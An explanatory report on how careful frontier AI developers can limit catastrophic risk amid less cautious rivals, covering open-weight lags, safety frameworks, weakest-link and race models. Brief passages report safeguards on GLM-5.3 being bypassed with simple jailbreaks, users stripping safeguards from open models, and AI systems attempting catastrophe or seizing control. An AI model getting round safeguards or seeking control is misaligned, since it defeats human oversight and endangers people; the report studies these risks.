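# Can the most ethical AI researchers govern dangerous AI development while less cautious developers exist elsewhere?

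## Who builds the most capable AI, and who limits what they build?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. These companies are called frontier developers. Some take more care than others over catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of control over AI systems or lasting damage to society. A model would carry such a risk if it could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, or if it took over AI research and built successors its makers could no longer correct. No authority governs all the developers, so what the careful ones can achieve depends heavily on who their rivals are and how fast those rivals catch up.

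### The companies at the frontier

American companies make the highest-ranked AI models. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that keeps statistics on the industry, names the largest American developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers. These laboratories have far fewer chips than the American companies, but their models compete worldwide.

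The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Some are small by American standards. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

Chinese developers have released many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. For example, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A closed model such as Claude stays on servers its developer controls, which lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open-weight release gives up these options permanently, since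 users can remove the safeguards and share copies. AISI also lists benefits, including that users can keep their data private and outside scientists can do safety research that requires access to the parameters. Developers outside China release open-weight models too, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December 2026.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to about eight. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons, and AISI and CAISI run their own tests.

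| Measured by | Ability and date | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI | General, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
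| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

Differences in models and dates explain some of the spread, and the choice of test questions explains a surprising amount of it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 24 October that Kimi had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. Three days later Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of the tests, so that 60% of the index now rests on private questions or withheld answers. Kimi scored 46 on the new version and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12.

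Developers cannot easily train for questions they have never seen, so the wider gap is probably more accurate. But the new tests also include scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34% and the best model 63%, and a different choice of subjects would have given a different gap.

All of these lags count from the day a closed model became public. As Raschka notes, a developer may have had the same ability in private for some time before that, which would make the true lag longer. The lag had been shrinking, at least in cyberattack skills, where AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025.

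### Why the group stays small

The main barrier to entry is computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It gives a speculative figure of ten times that for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled.

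Developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. These experiments show which ideas still work in a large model, so a laboratory with good ideas but few chips struggles to test them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of that year, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. US export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit their supply, although they can rent chips through the cloud, and smugglers bring some into China.

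Pay widens the gap between American and Chinese AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, while a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns between $100,000 and $200,000. Adjusted for purchasing power, the American salary is still about double. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The barrier is incomplete, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Another rich company, or a state, could in principle assemble enough of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves rent nearly all of their compute from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon.

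Followers can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the method has limits. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for several-fold less compute but not for a tenfold shortfall, and says the evidence is patchy. Even within that limit, each strong model that a careful developer sells helps its rivals build their next one, unless it keeps its best models to itself or to chosen customers.

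### What restrains a developer

Restraint can come from inside a company, from the law where it operates, or from an agreement between countries.

AI companies usually limit themselves through voluntary safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards they will have in place as their models become more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, sets thresholds, such as the ability to help someone produce chemical or biological weapons, and ties precautions to them (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, Anthropic planned to meet a higher threshold with automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and with tighter control over which employees could access the model's parameters. Anthropic wrote the policy, has rewritten it several times, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders are gaining some part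 in the process. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access like that of its own risk staff.

A pause commitment goes further than a list of safeguards, because the developer promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something of this kind in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would adopt common limits, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its makers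 train it to be a useful assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a note to its policy that it remains free to halt development whenever it thinks fit. Any company could write this, and it is much weaker than a promise to pause because it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

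Laws are binding, but only within a jurisdiction, the territory where a government can enforce them. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, even if they are based elsewhere. It does not govern what a Chinese company trains in China for Chinese customers. Legislatures are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

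No international agreement in force limits how capable a model anyone may train. Governments do cooperate on evaluating models. An international network for AI measurement and evaluation met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice, and AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for cyberattack skills. Neither activity gives anyone the power to stop a developer. Of these restraints, therefore, only national law can bind a frontier developer against its will today, and only where the state can enforce it.

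### Three ways of relying on conscientious researchers

People who trust the most ethical researchers to keep AI safe may expect them to refrain from dangerous work, to stay ahead of careless rivals, or to set precautions that other developers adopt by choice or because a law requires it. These expectations rest on different evidence, and the first two conflict, but people often fail to distinguish them.

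Refraining prevents a harm only if nobody else does the work instead, which looks doubtful for AI models given the figures above. If Anthropic stopped training models tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would already have products close to its best, and Moonshot's best model would be about three months behind. A delay of some months might still be worthwhile. Scientists in other fields have held back before, and what their rivals did next is the useful evidence here.

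A lead over careless rivals is easier to measure, and the lags in the table are rough estimates of its length. AISI treats the lag in cyberattack skills as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others can get similar abilities without the safeguards. The argument holds only if the leading developer is careful and uses its lead for safety, and test scores cannot establish either. To stay ahead, a developer also has to build the models it worries about instead of refraining, which gives its rivals something to distil.

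Having other developers copy the leader's precautions shifts work from the leader to everyone else. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wanted its framework to be an example for other companies drawing up their own. Whether that has worked depends on which companies published frameworks, how closely they followed them, and which legislatures made voluntary practices mandatory, all of which are on record. A developer that thinks the dangers are exaggerated has little reason to copy an expensive precaution unless a law or a customer requires it.

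Researchers, the companies that employ them and their governments may want different things. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and senior staff at Google, so concern about the pace extends beyond one careful company.

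The signatories' employers went on releasing stronger models. This is consistent with the statement, which asked for a way to slow every developer, but it shows that a shared worry changes little when each company still answers to its investors and customers. The signatories also did not all want the same thing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single actor is willing to stop on its own.

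The United States restricts chip exports to China, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards AI that matches the full range of human abilities. A government that fears falling behind may press a cautious company to move faster.

An individual researcher has less power than any of them. Since February 2026, Anthropic's staff have had wider channels for asking about or reporting possible breaches of its safety policy, with protection against retaliation. These channels are for breaches of the rules, so an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak has to persuade management or leave.

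## Why does one careless developer matter if the others are careful?

One developer can cause a catastrophe even if all the others are careful. If a company sells a model that can guide a customer through making a biological weapon, it helps very little that four other companies refused to. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used the term for shared goods whose supply equals the smallest amount any member of a community provides. In the opposite case, which he called best-shot, the largest single contribution determines the supply. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with city defences. A city with one wall is only as safe as the wall's lowest stretch, while the safety of a city with several walls depends on the highest one.

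*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to AI. It compares unsafe development to an infectious disease, which starts in one place and crosses borders. A breakthrough in making AI reliable would be a best shot, because every developer could use it once one team found it.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that each developer has some chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that these chances are independent, so that events at one developer have no bearing on events at another. Each gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Multiplying these figures gives the probability that they all do, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

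1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If four careful developers each had a risk of 1% a year and a fifth had a risk of 20%, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 23% a year. These figures are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 22% |
| The four remove their risk entirely | 20% |
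| The fifth developer halves its risk | 14% |
| The fifth becomes as careful as the others | 5% |

Even if the four careful developers closed down, the total risk would fall only to 20%. Halving the fifth developer's risk would lower it about six times as much as halving the risk of all the others. A careful company might therefore do more for safety by helping the fifth, for example by giving away its testing tools, than by perfecting its own precautions.

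Those precautions still reduce the total risk, whereas building up a stretch of Varian's wall that is already high adds no protection. Any of the five developers could cause the disaster, so each percentage point that a careful one takes off its own risk lowers the total by about 0.8 of a point.

How much the developers differ also matters. If the fifth had a risk of 2% rather than 20%, halving the risk from the other four would help more than halving the fifth's. Anyone who wants to concentrate on the least careful developer has to show that it is much more dangerous than the rest, not just somewhat less careful.

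By the same arithmetic, researchers who leave a company they distrust to found a more careful one add another source of risk. A sixth developer with a risk of 1% raises the total to about 24%. To reduce the overall danger, the new company would have to make the others safer or slow down the fifth.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers can be a problem even if none of them is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world and differ only in their judgement. Any of them can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it, with an independent random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.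 The action then happens too often, because only the most optimistic person has to favour it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so nobody should take it, and people's estimates of that value have independent errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. One person goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, with five people and 82% with ten. It rises because one person's overestimate is enough for the action to happen, and the highest of many estimates tends to be well above the truth even though their average tends to be close to it.

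In AI, the action might be releasing a model's parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can do very little evaluation and then freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Everyone in the model already means well, so good character does not remove the problem. Their mistakes come from misjudging the consequences, and a kind person can do that as easily as a selfish one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each of them kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite. Whether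 or not they were right, their decision ended the secrecy that four governments had maintained.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should lower their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share information and talk. This can fail when the people involved do not know who the others are, when the information is itself dangerous, or when they still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

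Another way is for each person to ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, since that is the only case where their choice makes a difference. For four people, under assumptions like those above, the best rule is to act only if one's estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. The chance that someone takes the harmful action then falls from about 50% to about 9%, while an action with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time. But people have to know roughly how many others could act, and few reason this way.

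The remaining option is to defer to a law, an institution or a vote, even while privately disagreeing. If the five people in the example held a majority vote, the harmful action would go ahead about 3% of the time instead of 58%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the fair point that the curse applies in full only to people who act naively on their first impressions. It considers 15 people deciding whether to write a risky paper, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly whether it would do good. Fully rational people who liked the idea would write the paper only about 15% of the time. On those figures, if the paper is harmful, the chance that somebody writes it is about 43%, compared with 99% if they all trust their first impressions. Careful individual reasoning therefore reduces the risk substantially, but a binding majority vote reduces it much further, to below 2%.

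A joint decision is hard to arrange for AI. Bostrom and colleagues note that when everyone defers to national laws, the unilateralist's curse can reappear between nations, because the country most optimistic about the action is the most likely to allow it. They also discuss five countries voting on a project to cool the climate, where one intends to go ahead whatever the result. Voting would correct the honest mistakes of the other four but would not stop the fifth.

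Bostrom and colleagues take seriously one objection to their principle, that history owes a lot to people who refused to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American policy in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that a fair vote might include the public as well as the insiders. The objection is more persuasive for actions that others can later correct than for an open-weight release, which is permanent.

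### How capabilities spread

A careless developer would be much less of a worry if its models were weak, but other developers gain the abilities of the leading models within months, in several ways.

Blomquist and colleagues observe that AI researchers have traditionally posted their papers and code for anyone to read, including careless developers. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work on safety makes models more powerful. For example, a better understanding of how a model works internally helps people supervise it, but may also help them build riskier systems. This complicates the advice to help the least careful developer. Testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are fairly safe to share. Research on making models reliable is harder to share without also strengthening a rival.

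Open-weight releases give users the whole model, and some users deliberately strip out its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they retrain the model. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta banned military uses in its licence, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

An open release also increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. If 10,000 groups each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be nearly 10%.

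A developer that sells access to a closed model can make distillation difficult but can't rule it out, and a government can punish distillation only where its laws apply. Stealing the parameters of the leader's best model would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief would have the model immediately without paying to train it. The usual measures of the lag wouldn't show this, because they rely on published test scores and a thief has no reason to publish any.

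The lag is now short for openly released models. A 2024 Epoch AI study cited by Özcan and colleagues put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Raschka measured it on the day each model's parameters came out and found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. These figures show no steady trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

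*How far behind are open models?* also found a wider gap on private questions. Across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also finds that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within about a year, but that projects far ahead from a few data points. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap in cyberattack skills had stayed roughly the same since July.

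Even with a steady gap, the models available to everyone keep getting more dangerous. On three of AISI's new cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's parameters in November. Neither model completed the hardest range.

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could create sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. About five months later, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, so Anthropic's caution was no longer enough to keep them restricted. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with safeguards. They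 work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of safeguards deserves some caution. But the spread of the abilities is well supported, since CAISI and Epoch AI also rank GLM-5.3 highly among open-weight models for cyber skills.

### When the argument is weaker

The weakest-link calculation assumes that developers' risks are independent, but they aren't, because developers use similar methods, hire from one another and read the same news. This makes little difference to the total. If four developers each have a 1% risk and the fifth has a 20% risk, the total must lie between 20%, if the disasters overlap as much as possible, and 24%, if they never overlap.

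The effect that one developer's behaviour can have on another's risk matters much more. *Safety Cases* (2024) discusses this for AI systems within a single company. If staff catch one system attempting something catastrophic, they can shut down all the similar ones, so the danger is mainly that an attempt succeeds before they catch any. Suppose developers caught nine in ten such attempts, and all of them stopped for good after the first one caught. The chance of a catastrophe would then be at most 10%, however many developers there were. This would be a strong answer to the weakest-link argument if near misses became public and the careless developer also stopped. A company gets no safer from near misses if it hides its own or ignores other companies'.

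A careless rival could also raise the risk at the four careful developers above 1%. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms shift resources from safety to speed when there are more of them in the race.

Another objection is that the careless developer may be too weak to do the worst damage. If it takes six months to reach the dangerous level of ability, its risk in the first year falls from 20% to about 11%, and the total for all five developers falls to about 14%. In the second year, its risk returns to 20%. For a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, a lag only delays the risk. The objection is stronger for harms that depend on relative power. An AI system that tried to seize control would have to overcome any stronger systems defending against it, so a developer that stayed behind might never pose that threat.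 The leaders' safety would then matter more, since they would meet the newest dangers first.

Careful developers may also be able to use their lead to protect everyone, which would make a weakest-link problem more like a best-shot one, where the outcome depends on the best single effort. There is good evidence for this in computer security. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

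But a vulnerability stays dangerous until users install the repair, and attackers can use the repair to find the vulnerability. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Varian showed that an attacker gives up when attacking costs more, relative to the reward, than defending does. Attacks this cheap make attackers less likely to give up, unless AI lowers the cost of finding and installing repairs at least as quickly.

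Defence therefore works best where a fix exists and reaches people faster than the attack does. Automatic updates make this possible for much ordinary software. Stopping a new pathogen this way is much harder, because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture and must then reach millions of people.

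## How does competition push careful developers to take risks?

A developer that would prefer to move slowly may still cut its safety work if a rival looks likely to overtake it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, as the most severe. On average, the specialists gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years. Their definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so the figure covers much more than mass death. The figure is also only the specialists' opinion of how dangerous competition is, and a model is needed to explain how the pressure works.

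### How a leader loses its caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

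A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d. The leader wants the highest safety level at which the follower will not try to overtake it. If the leader chooses s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − d. The follower has two options:

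- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- If it cuts its own safety to just under s − d, it wins, which is worth almost s − d.

Staying behind is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader's highest uncontested safety level is therefore d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

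With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The enmity in this formula is the follower's, so even a leader that bears its rival no ill will must give up most of its precautions if it wants to win.

Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to reach this point gradually. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts at complete safety, a level of 1. The follower can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader regains first place by going slightly below 1, and the follower responds by cutting a little more. This continues until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, where a further cut no longer benefits the follower. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety standards because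 its rivals might lower theirs.

Under the same assumptions, if the leader stayed at complete safety and accepted defeat, the follower would win with a safety level of almost 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. The paper does not discuss this result, which favors refusing to compete but depends on the follower fearing disaster as much as the leader does. A follower that underestimated the danger would have little reason to keep its safety so high.

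The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. When capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

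Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When every team's capability is public, more teams increase the danger because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The average gap is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, where extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

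Surprisingly, teams in the race take the fewest risks when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because none can tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

That result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Secrecy then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up in private can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Real developers watch and respond to one another for years, so this model is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose their progress.

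In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models what would happen if every developer published its advances immediately. None could get ahead, so in the model they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real open releases, however, come late and leave things out. The model also counts only the danger of AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, so it leaves out the risk that people misuse what developers publish.

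Gan separates two reasons a developer goes faster than is good for the group. It wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and it bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. In an illustrative scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace they would choose together, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4%. The prize accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. But the 75% is an assumption, and if the figure is 25%, the prize accounts for 44% of the difference.

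### What people did in an experimental race

These models assume that developers calculate their best move, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They put them in pairs, and each person played a company racing against the other's. In every round, both chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points each round:

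| Own choice | If the opponent plays Safe | If the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

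Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

Their choices often lowered their expected scores. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, where the gamble made sense, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

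The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. Participants' odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 45% chance to about 66%. In another analysis, planned in advance, that allowed for some pairs being generally more prone to Unsafe play than others, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

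The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After playing Unsafe themselves, participants were slightly more likely to play it again when they were ahead.

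Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. An Unsafe player risked only a few pounds of their own, whereas a reckless AI developer also endangers everyone else.

### Is AI an arms race?

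If developers do copy one another, it matters whether each would be careful if it knew the others would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two developers does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In that game, each developer does best by matching the other, and both would rather hold back together than race together.

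Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people too readily assume the first game. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

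Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whatever B does, with a payoff of 9 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if B builds.

Now suppose the two sides are deciding whether to build AI, and that if either builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. A side that builds alone uses up 1 to do so, then loses 10 half the time and gains 10 half the time, for an average of −1.

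| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should now hold back if B does and build if B builds, which makes the game a stag hunt. More generally, if the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45% and a stag hunt when p is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side has a reason to build even if the other does.

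The payoffs are invented, and they make a disaster no worse than losing the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, leaves out the cost of building and lets a disaster be worse than losing. If winning has value W and a disaster does harm D, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster, p, is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%.

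*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes two people who think racing is unavoidable. One of them, the commentator Hunter Ash, argues that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without using them, whereas building a superhuman AI and using it are the same act. A side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By the formula above, a threshold that high is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

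Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that falling months behind could mean never catching up, which would make any agreement unstable. This is a better objection, because players in a stag hunt will hold back only if they trust each other. In Grace's example with a 50% chance of disaster, A should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that B will too. If the loss from being beaten were 20 instead of 10, A would need to be 90% sure. If the race is a stag hunt, mutual restraint could last, but each rival would still need good evidence of what the other is doing.

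Grace's later articles distinguish what people are doing from what is good for them. In TIME in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because they think they would be more careful than Bob, who might sprint too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. If the horses may be full of soldiers, a city has little reason to join in just because others are doing it.

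### What decides which game it is

Grace is right that many developers racing does not prove that racing is wise. But a careful developer has to deal with what its rivals believe, even if they are wrong. Suppose that in Grace's example A thinks the chance of disaster is 50% while B thinks it is 5%. B values building alone at 8 and building alongside A at −1.5, compared with −10 for holding back while A builds, so B will build whatever A does. A can predict this, so it expects −6 from building and −10 from holding back, and it builds too. One sceptic is enough to start a race that A thinks has a 50% chance of disaster. Evidence that changed B's mind would do more to prevent this race than making A more ethical.

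Racing can also change a rival's mind for the worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that speeds up out of caution may create the competitor it feared. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.)

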